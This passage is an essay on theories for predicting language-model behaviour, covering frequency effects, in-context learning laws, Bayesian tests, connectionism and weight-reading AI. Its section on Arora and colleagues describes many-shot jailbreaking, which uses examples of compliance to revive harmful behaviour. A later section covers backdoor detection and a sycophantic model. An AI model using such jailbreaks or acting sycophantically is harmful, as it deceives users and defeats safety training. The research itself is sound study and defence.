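The difficulty of counting longer lists can't explain why 30 was easier than 29. Across lengths from 1 to 100, accuracy also followed the number's frequency in web text more closely than its size. When GPT-4 counted letters, the rank correlation was 0.88 with frequency and 0.76 with size. For GPT-3.5 the difference was small (0.84 and 0.81), and size had a separate effect in both models.

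The theory also passed a test where it predicts almost no difference in accuracy. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4's accuracy at sorting numbers was 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

In an even more demanding test, McCoy and colleagues predicted the models' wrong answers. They replaced one word in each sentence with an unlikely word spelled almost the same way, and predicted that the models would decode it as the likely original. Both models made this error more often than they gave the correct word.

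### What the theory got wrong or left open

The results for other ciphers only partly fit the theory. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages when the letters had moved by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts in web text. It decoded fewer than 3% with any other shift. Its accuracy with a shift of two was only 2%, so the pattern can't be explained by small shifts being easier. But a shift of 13 (rot-13) is by far the most common, and GPT-4 did worse on it (50%) than on shifts of one (82%) and three (76%). McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from the collection in which they counted ciphers. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and outsiders can't check it without the training data.

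In one message, GPT-4 also decoded "decision" as the much rarer word "decryption". The instructions had mentioned codes, so the mistake came from the rest of the prompt and not from how common the answer is in general.

The theory predicts which of two cases is harder, but not by how much, so a fall from 51% to 45% would have agreed with it just as the actual fall to 13% did. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle, so the figures show that the effect exists but not how much it matters to an ordinary user. However, a separate group led by Zhaofeng Wu reached compatible conclusions in the same year with different tasks. For example, models were worse at working out what a Python program does when list items were numbered from one instead of Python's usual zero.

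Someone with GPT-4's weights could have run all the same prompts, but without the theory they would have had little reason to compare lists of 29 letters with lists of 30. The researchers did use the weights of one network, the much older GPT-2, to check how probable their sentences were.

New abilities remain hard to predict from the training task. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests of whether a model can track a false belief, such as that of someone who thinks an object is still where they left it because they didn't see anyone move it. In one study, GPT-4 solved about as many of these problems as six-year-old children do. The argument about probable answers gave no reason to expect this of GPT-4 in particular.

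### The retest on a reasoning model

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through problems step by step before answering, probably in addition to much next-word prediction, so it wasn't obvious whether o1 would still favor probable answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on a September 2024 preview of o1.

o1 often did much better than earlier models, but the probability of the answer still mattered in all four tasks that varied it. On ciphers, accuracy was 47% for the least probable sentences and 92% for the most probable. That gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38.

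With o1, the advantage of common tasks mostly disappeared. It formed acronyms from second letters correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But scores so close to 100% can't show a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder by having o1 sort words that all began with "i" and decode less probable sentences shifted by 12 or 13 letters. The common version of each task was again easier for o1.

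They also compared the number of tokens in o1's reasoning, which OpenAI disclosed even though it hid the text. o1 used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, even though it got nearly all of both right. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

o1-preview is now two years old, so we can't infer from these figures how current models behave. If a newer model gets nearly every item right, we would need harder items or token counts to find out whether the effect remains.

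McCoy and colleagues conclude that the results support their approach. They argue that o1 is good at these tasks because OpenAI trained it to reason, and sensitive to probability because OpenAI also trained it to predict text. This explanation is a little too flexible, because if the sensitivity had vanished, they could have credited the reasoning training for that as well. To rule out more results in advance, a theory of models with several stages of training would have to specify how much each stage contributes. The narrower prediction that probable answers are easier could have failed on o1, but it held.

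### Memorizing and generalizing

Some theories predict a network's actual probabilities, not only which task is harder. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues built one for small transformers they trained themselves (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). The theory covers *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from the examples in its prompt.

In the simplest of the three tasks, the network is shown a series of balls drawn from an urn and must predict the next one. The training data come from D urns, each with its own mix of colors. There are two sensible ways to make the prediction. A *memorizing* predictor uses the mixes of the D urns and estimates which urn the balls came from. A *generalizing* predictor allows for every possible mix and relies on the counts of each color.

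Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90% red and the other 20% red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor assigns a 92% probability to the mostly red urn and an 84% probability to the next ball being red. The generalizing predictor puts the probability of red at (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The other two tasks also have memorizing and generalizing solutions. In one, the network estimates a noisy linear function from examples. In the other, it labels an item using labeled items earlier in the sequence.

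The memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training data because those balls come from the D urns, but networks trained with many urns mostly generalize. With an intermediate number of urns, they generalize early in training and later switch to memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss, which is a predictor's average error, and complexity. A list of urns is longer than a rule for counting, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. Memorizing therefore starts at a disadvantage and has to make up for it with more accurate predictions, much as a longer theory pays for itself in minimum description length once there are enough data. The log-odds in favor of memorizing are

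η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data for each into the smallest file they can. They fit α, β and γ to the networks' outputs. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence build up more and more slowly, because a network's loss also falls more and more slowly during training.

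The theory's prediction for the next ball is an average of the two predictors, in which memorizing has the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)). For example, let α = 0.5, let γΔL = 0.1 and let the complexity term be 5. These are invented values, and they give η = 0.1√N − 5:

| Training steps (N) | Log-odds of memorizing (η) | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | about 2% |
| 2,500 | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 99% |

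Doubling the complexity term makes the switch take four times as long. If a longer list of urns raises the term from 5 to 10, the network reaches 50% after 10,000 steps instead of 2,500. More urns also reduce ΔL, because someone who knows a great many urns makes nearly the same predictions as someone who allows for every mix. As ΔL approaches zero, the time until the switch grows without limit.

### How well the trade-off predicts outputs

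Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to outputs from 11 training runs, using only some combinations of training length and number of tasks. They then predicted the outputs for other combinations, without using the weights at any point. They repeated this 72 times with networks of different widths, prompts of different lengths and tasks of different sizes. On average, predicted and actual outputs had a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, an R² of 0.97 for the linear functions, and 92% agreement for the labels.

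These figures slightly overstate how much the three parameters contribute. In most conditions, the network behaves much like one of the two predictors, which come from probability theory and have no fitted numbers. The parameters mainly determine where the network shifts from one to the other. But the theory also described that shift well. Its weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a separate measure of how close each network was to memorizing, which the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula.

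The formula also led to new predictions, including that the time until a network switches to memorizing grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. The networks followed this prediction fairly well, except that the last two switched later than expected. Another prediction was that networks trained on a great many tasks would still move slowly toward memorizing. The new experiments showed this, although earlier work by Allan Raventós and others had claimed that such networks only get closer to generalizing.

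Wider networks memorize more, and the formula matches this only because the researchers fit a lower β to those networks, so the match was not a prediction. The researchers found, however, that β falls exponentially with width, so the next step could be to predict β for a new width before training a network of that width.

Wurgaft and colleagues didn't need the weights, but they did need to know every task in the training data, which they knew because they had generated the data. Nobody has a list of every task in a chatbot's training data, and internet text isn't divided into distinct tasks.

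Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the formula only on the kind of sequences the networks had seen in training, and on tasks with two main strategies. Networks trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it can use at least four strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding more strategies would be straightforward. That may be true when a researcher already knows the strategies, but with a commercial model, finding them would take most of the effort.

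### A learning curve for real models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a formula very similar to the one for the film reviews, on real language models as well as small ones. Suppose a model is deciding between the task that the prompt illustrates and some alternative. Before any examples, it gives them the probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. A typical example has probability P⁺ under the illustrated task and P⁻ under the alternative. After n examples, the odds in favor of the illustrated task are

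w/(1 − w) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

where K allows for examples that are more or less informative than one full update. Taking logarithms gives the familiar a + bn, with a = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) and b = K ln(P⁺/P⁻). The model then gives the next correct example a probability of

p = wP⁺ + (1 − w)P⁻

This probability levels off at P⁺, so the curve also fits a model that has recognized the task but can't always do it.

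Arora and colleagues compared their law with three other curves: a power law, a bounded version of it, and a logistic curve. In the following table, lower numbers are better, and each error is a fraction of the average probability being predicted:

| Curve | Small networks, fit to the whole curve | Small networks, forecast from the first 5% | Real models, fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
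| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

Small networks were trained on artificial sequences from five sources. Four laws, one of them Bayesian, fit the networks' behavior about equally well, but the Bayesian law was the best at predicting the remaining 95% of a curve from its first 5%. That makes it the most useful of the four for predicting what a model will do with 200 examples after testing it with ten.

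The real models were seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, though the logistic curve beat the Bayesian law by a small but significant margin. This comparison also measured how well each curve fit the data, which is easier than forecasting. Many models got worse near the end of the longest prompts they could take, so the researchers left out the last tenth. That is a reasonable way to compare curves, but the Bayesian law doesn't predict the decline.

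The best reason to prefer the Bayesian law is that researchers can check what its parameters mean. The parameter ρ is meant to reflect how common each source was in training. The five artificial sources were equally common, and the fitted values of ρ came out roughly equal. A power law has no parameter that can be checked this way.

Arora and colleagues also used the parameters to study safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply too. The researchers compared a Llama model before and after its instruction training and found that the training lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but didn't stop the examples from eventually bringing it back. In the film-review formula, this would be like lowering a from −4 to −8 while b stays at 0.5, so the model would need 16 examples instead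 of eight to reach 50%.

If this claim is right, such training delays the problem rather than solving it. But the claim depends on a Bayesian interpretation of the parameters, and curves without that interpretation fit real models just as well. In the small networks, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed more than the starting probabilities, and with enough of this training all four curves fit worse. Arora and colleagues say only that real models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning.

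### The martingale test

Arora and colleagues tested one Bayesian formula. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have if it treats the order of the data as irrelevant, whatever its starting beliefs.

They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients means nothing. Based on the 50 results, the model should therefore give the 51st patient and the 100th the same chance of recovery, if they are alike in other ways. More generally, for every k,

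p(next item = z | data) = p(kth item from now = z | data)

The generalizing predictor for the urns has this property, called the *martingale property*. After three red balls and one blue, it gives a 2/3 chance that the next ball is red. To find the chance of red for the ball after that, we have the predictor generate the next ball. If that ball is red, the forecast for red rises to 5/7, and if it is blue, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3, the same as before, because a ball generated by the predictor adds no information about the urn.

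Suppose a model puts too much weight on the latest ball, so that its forecast of red is 80% after an imagined red and 55% after an imagined blue. The weighted average is about 72%. The model has become more confident of red by generating its own data, without learning anything. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The martingale property held when the models generated only a few new items, but their predictions drifted when they generated longer sequences. In some settings, the models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

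That conclusion is a little too broad. A language model's successive predictions always multiply into a single probability distribution over whole texts, so in that sense they can't contradict each other. The violations show that the model predicts later items will differ from earlier ones. This is often sensible with text, where a list may have a trend or come to an end, and a Bayesian who thought the order might matter could fail the test too. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly say that the right question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian.

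The test does count against theories in which the model treats examples as interchangeable draws, including Arora and colleagues' law and the Bayesian reading of the film-review formula. These theories can't be exactly right for these models, but they may still be good approximations when the examples are real and the model has to supply only the next answer.

### Whether a failed law can be a benchmark

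Ku and colleagues argue that a Bayesian model can be useful even if a system only roughly matches it, because the mismatches show what still needs explaining. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. For any two events A and B, it must also be true that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

When researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate probabilities, its answers systematically broke the rules of probability, in ways similar to people's answers. Its answers to repeated questions about the same event varied most when the probability was near 50%.

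That pattern is a clue about the algorithm. Estimating a probability p by averaging k yes/no samples gives answers with a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Researchers can test whether GPT-4 does something similar, though the pattern doesn't prove that it does.

The theory of rational choice is a similar benchmark. With chain-of-thought reasoning, language models choose between gambles almost exactly as someone who maximizes expected winnings would. Without it, their choices are noisy and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities. The theory does not correctly describe models that answer without reasoning, but it helps show what the reasoning changes.

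Ku and colleagues are right about this, within limits. A benchmark should show how a system without the flaw would behave, as the martingale property does by requiring a drift of exactly zero. A logistic curve doesn't do this, even if it fits the data better. But calling a theory a benchmark can also be a way to avoid ever giving it up. A company that wants to know how many examples it takes to jailbreak its model needs an accurate forecast, and for that purpose there is no reason to prefer a Bayesian law that does no better than a logistic curve.

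### Forecasts from inside the network

People who have the weights can also try to predict behavior from what happens inside the network, as Jing Huang and others did in the 2025 experiments that Geiger and colleagues cite.

One study looked for internal variables that play a causal role in how a model solves a task, and used them to predict whether the model's answers would be correct. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On inputs that differed in kind from those used to build the predictor, these variables predicted correctness better than internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

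This is better evidence about out-of-distribution behavior than most of the behavioral theories offer. Wurgaft and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of sequences, and Arora and colleagues extended their curves to more examples of the same task. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on unusual tasks but predicted which groups of items would be harder, not which individual answers would be wrong.

Huang and others compared internal features only with one another, so their results don't show that internal features beat a good behavioral theory. Their method also requires running at least part of the network on each new prompt. It is often just as easy to run the whole network and read its answer, although the answer alone doesn't show whether it is correct. The argument about probable answers applies before anyone runs the prompt, and to models whose weights are private.

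Shift ciphers would be a good way to compare the two approaches directly. Researchers could take a model with public weights and fit two predictors of its errors, one using the frequency of each shift and the probability of each sentence, and the other using the internal variables that track the shift. They could then test how well each predicts which messages the model gets wrong, using shifts that were not used to fit either predictor.

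## What human understanding requires and whether it is needed

People may want a theory of a network's behavior because they can understand the theory, even when running the network would predict the behavior just as well. Whether that is a good reason depends on what understanding is and who needs it. Psychologists argued about much the same question when they began using small neural networks as models of the mind.

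### A network that reads aloud

In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a network on almost 3,000 one-syllable English words. It learned to turn the spelling of nearly all of them into the right sounds, and its errors were largest on the kinds of words that people read slowly, such as rare words with irregular spellings. Psychologists call models of this type *connectionist*.

Michael McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they can help psychologists develop theories. A theory has to specify which features of a system matter and how they produce the behavior. The builders of a network choose the number of units, how the input is coded and the learning rule, and training then sets the connection strengths. They can inspect every connection strength and still not know which features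 make the network succeed. McCloskey compared networks to laboratory animals, which researchers can study more freely than people but which are not theories of human disease.

Psychologists soon had a reason to care about this distinction, because the reading network pronounced made-up words such as "mave" much worse than people do. Some critics blamed the model's central idea, that a single mechanism handles both regular and irregular words, while its defenders blamed details such as the small training vocabulary. In 1996, David Plaut and colleagues kept the single mechanism but changed how letters and sounds were coded, and their network read made-up words about as well as people. The first network's weights determined every mistake it made, but they couldn't settle the dispute, because it was about what other networks would do.

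In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green imagines a network with 326 units that correctly predicts how people perform some mental task. It would be ridiculous to conclude that exactly 326 units govern the task, since 325 or 350 might have done as well. In older theories of memory, each part had a function. Psychologists could justify the short-term store by pointing to what would go wrong without it, but nobody can justify unit 123 in a network this way.

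Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, also describes a historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings, such as the state of the economy and the morale of the population. The network gives the right outcome for each uprising, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions. Green calls such a network just a machine for computing the right results, which is slightly too harsh. If the network also got the outcome right for uprisings it hadn't been trained on, the historian would know that the chosen conditions contain enough information to predict the outcome, but not which of them mattered or why.

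Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replies that Green is wrong to look for the theory in the model, because theories are put forward by scientists. The terms of a connectionist theory describe what networks do as a whole, not their units and connections, and researchers discover these terms by experimenting on networks.

His best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. A patient might read "cat" as "cot", which looks similar, or as "dog", which is similar in meaning. Tim Shallice and Geoffrey Hinton had reproduced this mixture of errors by damaging a trained network. Plaut and Shallice then varied the architecture, the training procedure and other details, and the mixture persisted. They traced it to a property all the versions shared. Each network had learned a stable pattern of activity, called an *attractor*, for each word's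 meaning, and it settled into that pattern whenever its activity came close. Damage can make the activity settle into the attractor of a neighboring word.

This is Levins's method of trusting a result that differently built models share, and it answers Green's complaint about unit 123. The claim that the network has attractors for word meanings is part of the explanation, and someone could refute it by finding a network that makes the same errors without attractors. In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, Seidenberg (1993) likewise treated connectionism as a potential source of a few general principles that apply to many abilities.

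McCloskey and Goldsmith agree that a working network is not yet a theory, even of the people it imitates. The dispute over "mave" shows that it is not yet a theory of its own behavior either.

### Writing the theory down

Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, argue that psychologists should express their theories as working computational models because this forces them to state intuitions they would otherwise never examine. One of their examples is the choice between two 12-inch pizzas and one 18-inch pizza. Many people feel that two pizzas must be more food. The area of a circle is πr², so the two small pizzas total 2 × π × 6² ≈ 226 square inches, and the large one is π × 9² ≈ 254.

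The formula corrects the intuition, but to use it we also have to decide what "more pizza" means. Someone who likes the crust would compare circumferences instead. The two small pizzas have about 75 inches of crust, while the large one has 57. We had to make a similar decision with the film-review formula about which reviews to count in n.

Guest and Martin describe research as a path on which every step constrains the next, and they predict more failed replications and incoherent theories if psychologists keep avoiding formal models. That prediction seems too confident, since a precise model can rest on data that don't replicate. Their argument that formal models expose hidden assumptions is convincing, but formality alone isn't enough. A file of weights is completely formal, yet it exposes no gaps in anyone's reasoning because it didn't come from anyone's reasoning. Researchers benefit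 from having to turn a belief about the network into a formula that could be wrong.

### The microprocessor experiment

If full information about a system were enough to understand it, standard methods of analysis should work very well on a computer chip. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed its circuits and built an exact simulation of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, treating it as an organism and each game as one of its behaviors. They then analyzed the chip with the methods neuroscientists use to study brains.

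"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled the transistors in a simulated chip one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. The chip ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, and a game fails without one of them because its code happens to need that operation. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong is responsible for Donkey Kong.

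"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, much as researchers look for brain cells that respond to features of an image. It found a few with strong and regular responses, but none had much to do with producing the picture. A statistical method that summarizes many signals with a few did better, partly recovering the chip's clock and the signal that controls whether it reads or writes memory. None of the analyses came close to the account an engineering student learns, in which the chip has registers for storing numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and instructions that move numbers between them.

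Jonas and Kording concluded that more data of the same kind would not have helped, because they already had all of it. The analyses lacked concepts such as "register" and "instruction", which engineers use to group transistors and decide what to measure.

The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of neuroscience, because Donkey Kong is a poor choice of behavior for finding out how a chip adds numbers. It would be more sensible to start with a program that adds two and two. Researchers who study language models can choose simple cases like this, since they can write any prompt they like. A chip also differs from a trained network in that its designer knew the right concepts from the start, while a network's have to be found, if they exist.

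Sometimes the concepts already exist in another field. Futrell and Mahowald argue that anyone who wants to understand how a language model handles language must use the constructs of linguistics or reinvent them. They mention experiments on networks that learned to turn statements into questions. We can turn "the dog will bark" into "will the dog bark?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules agree on this sentence, but for "the dog that can swim will bark", the first gives the ungrammatical "can the dog that swim will bark?" Without the concept of a main clause, a researcher would have little reason to test that sentence. Early recurrent networks learned to rely on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and others found that a different training objective led networks to learn the correct rule from the same data.

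In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording suggest that we understand a trained network much better through the code that produced it than through its connections or the responses of its units. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognizes objects, but the finished network has millions of weights. They conjecture that the same is true of the brain, and that neuroscientists should therefore pay more attention to learning and development.

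This is a good reason to study training, but the 100 lines are only part of the description. The network learns mostly from perhaps a million labeled images, which the code only loads. Someone who understands every line may have no idea whether the network will recognize a sheep on a beach. The kind of understanding Lillicrap and Kording describe explains how such networks come about, but someone can have it and still know very little about what a particular network will do.

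### What counts as understanding

The philosopher Henk de Regt connects understanding with the ability to use a theory. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much.

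The film-review formula passes this test for anyone comfortable with log-odds. They can see at once that doubling b would halve the number of examples the model needs, and that lowering a would increase it. A person with only the weights would have to run the network to find this out. De Regt's test depends on the person, since a formula intelligible to a statistician may mean nothing to a company's lawyer.

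Daniel Wilkenfeld defends a different account in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). On his view, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a smaller store of facts. For example, one person might memorize the table's four probabilities for zero, four, eight and twelve reviews, while another remembers only that the log-odds start at −4 and rise by half a point per review. The second person can rebuild the table and also work out that the probability at ten reviews is 73%. This resembles the argument from description length, except that Wilkenfeld counts only information that is useful to the person in their situation. His account does not require that person to be human.

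Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a theory can aid understanding even if parts of it are false. She compares a good model to a fabric sample in a shop, which shows the color and texture of the cloth. Customers know to ignore the sample's size and zigzag edges. In the same way, a false model can draw attention to a feature it shares with its subject, as long as the falsehood doesn't matter for the purpose. She calls such models *felicitous falsehoods*. The film-review formula treats all reviews as equally informative, which is surely false. The falsehood is felicitous for estimating how many examples change the model's behavior, but not for finding the single review that changes it most. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, require at least the central beliefs to be true.

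All of these accounts favor a short theory over a list of weights for human purposes. De Regt's seems the most useful here because it describes something people can do and others can check. Wilkenfeld and Elgin each leave a judgment about usefulness or purpose to the person who claims to understand, and people aren't very good at making that judgment.

### The feeling of understanding

People usually decide they understand something because they feel that they do. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. He attributed much of the feeling to two well-documented biases. Overconfidence bias makes people too sure of their beliefs, and hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once they know it. Ptolemy's account of the planets and Galen's of the human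 body presumably felt as satisfying to their followers as modern theories do to us.

In the same year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Their ratings fell after they had to write step-by-step explanations, because they had mistaken familiarity with the devices for knowledge of how they work.

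We can make the same mistake with a short theory of a language model. "The model weighs evidence from the examples" feels like an explanation partly because people weigh evidence too. That feeling would be just as strong if the theory were false, so we need a test that doesn't depend on the feeling.

We can test whether people with the theory predict the network's behavior better than people without it. Suppose two groups see that a model follows the length rule 12% of the time after four reviews and 50% after eight. We teach one group the log-odds formula and let neither group run the network. Asking for the probability at twelve reviews would be a bad test, because anyone who extends a straight line from 12% through 50% gets 88%, the same as the formula.

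A better question is when a second model will reach 50% if it follows the rule only about 2% of the time after eight reviews but gains as much from each further review as the first model does. The formula starts from log-odds of −4 and adds 0.5 per review, which gives sixteen reviews in total. The straight line adds 9.5 percentage points per review, which gives thirteen. We can then run the second model to see which group was closer. If the group with the formula does no better than the other, the formula hasn't improved their understanding, even if they find it satisfying.

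Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used a similar test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They asked people to predict the outputs of classifiers for text and tabular data, with and without automatic explanations of the classifiers' decisions. The explanations clearly helped for only a few combinations of method and data. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them, which is what Trout would have expected. The study tested explanations of individual decisions by fairly simple classifiers, so it doesn't show that general theories of language models would also fail to help.

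Someone can also predict correctly without understanding. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer without knowing why storms happen, and a person with a good memory can answer questions about familiar cases. But the sailor would fail if asked what would happen after someone lowered the reading by pumping air out of the room. Questions about changes that nobody has yet made therefore test understanding better than more questions of the usual kind.

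### Whether prediction is enough

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the case for being satisfied with a tool that predicts accurately even if no person understands why. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extraordinarily accurate but gives biologists no short explanation to reason with. If similar tools lead to drugs that reach the brain or to electrical stimulation that stops seizures, patients probably won't mind that nobody understands them. The US government's two main science agencies together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times what it spends on its agency for the arts. On this argument, the public is paying for useful results rather than for the pleasure scientists get from understanding.

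Doctors have long used some treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They could rely on it because they had seen its effects in people much like their next patient.

The Transmitter answers the argument with an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next, which it did very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational forces on the planets. The forces it gave were nonsense, and the law of gravitation they implied differed from one subset of the data to another. The network had apparently learned many local rules of thumb that together worked for the training orbits, but an engineer couldn't use them to send a rocket to the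 moon.

Newton's law barely improved predictions of the planets' positions when it replaced Ptolemy's circles upon circles, as The Transmitter notes. Newton's law was better because it was short and also explained falling apples and tides. This is an argument for compression that transfers to other problems, and Vafa's transformer failed because it lacked this. But the experiment doesn't show that a person has to do the compressing. A future network might find the law of gravitation and apply it to rockets without anyone being able to read the law in the network.

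Someone can predict what a language model will do by running it, without understanding why it does it. Like the doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked, a company can do without an explanation if the next case resembles those it has already seen and a mistake would be easy to notice and do little harm. This is usually true of a shop that uses a model to sort customer emails, but not of a developer who has to decide whether last month's test results still hold for a model used in a new country.

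### AI systems that read weights

The argument so far assumes that a human is trying to understand the network, but the weights may be unreadable only to humans. An AI system could perhaps read them directly and answer our questions about the network, and then nobody would need a theory short enough for a person to understand. Two papers from 2026 tested how close language models are to doing this.

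In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to read the weights of tiny transformers. Each target had about 2,000 weights and a single layer, and sorted four-token inputs into ten classes. At first, the language model had to compute the output of one block of the target network in a single pass, and its accuracy stalled at 45%. The researchers found that it had learned to ignore the block's weights and use only the block's inputs, a shortcut that is enough to score 45.1%.

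They then had the reader do only the multiplications by the target's weights, in five passes, while ordinary code combined the results and did the remaining steps. With this help, the reader simulated networks it hadn't seen before with 99.0% accuracy. This shows that a language model can learn to extract usable numbers from weights. But it is a very inefficient way to find out what a network does, because the reader has over a million times as many weights as the network it imitates, and running that network would give exact results.

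The more useful experiment dealt with *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer simple questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has units that never activate. The training examples contained ordinary defects but no backdoors. They used the reader's answers to rate how suspicious other networks looked. For one standard kind of backdoor, a random tampered network rated as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mixture of four kinds, including two designed to be hard to see, the figure was 81%. A hand-made statistic scored 93% on the kind that suited it but 45% on a fainter one, while the reader scored between 74% and 89% on all four.

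At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks. If ten of 1,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag about nine of them and 198 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

A reader that started from a model trained to simulate networks scored 73% on the mixed backdoors, compared with 81% for one that started without this training. Kabra and colleagues had expected the training to help with diagnosis. The reader with the training did better on a few questions about how information flows through the network and worse on others. Even for a machine, reproducing a network's calculations is a different ability from saying something general about it.

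That reader was a specialist, but Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without any special training or tools. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each on five collections of pictures, pasted all the weights into a prompt as text, and asked what the network had learned to recognize. The model couldn't run the classifier or any other code.

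Some of its observations were impressive. It worked out that one classifier had stopped training after about three updates. It also identified the training data of some classifiers as CIFAR-10, a very well-known image dataset with four vehicle classes and six animal classes, and found that their last-layer weights separate the same four outputs from the other six.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs without changing anything else. The model found the group of four in its new place but still assigned class names in the usual order, so every name was wrong. It also identified all three classifiers that he had trained on pictures of fast food as CIFAR-10 classifiers. It mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and it labeled an output associated with trees "frog." When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within each part of a CIFAR-10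 classifier, which made it less accurate than guessing, the model still suggested CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence.

Ahmed concludes that the model combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets, and he found no sign that it could trace a calculation from the input to the output. Most of these results come from single runs, and he didn't directly ask the model to compute an output from an input. The test also wasn't meant to show what AI systems can do with tools. With a programming environment, the same model could run the classifier and experiment on it, as human researchers do.

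Ahmed wrote partly in response to a report by Takehi and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By his account, they found that Astra could identify which game a small network had learned to play, and that it raised a language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. He doesn't dispute these results, but notes that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. Astra failed to identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user). It succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns, which requires running the models.

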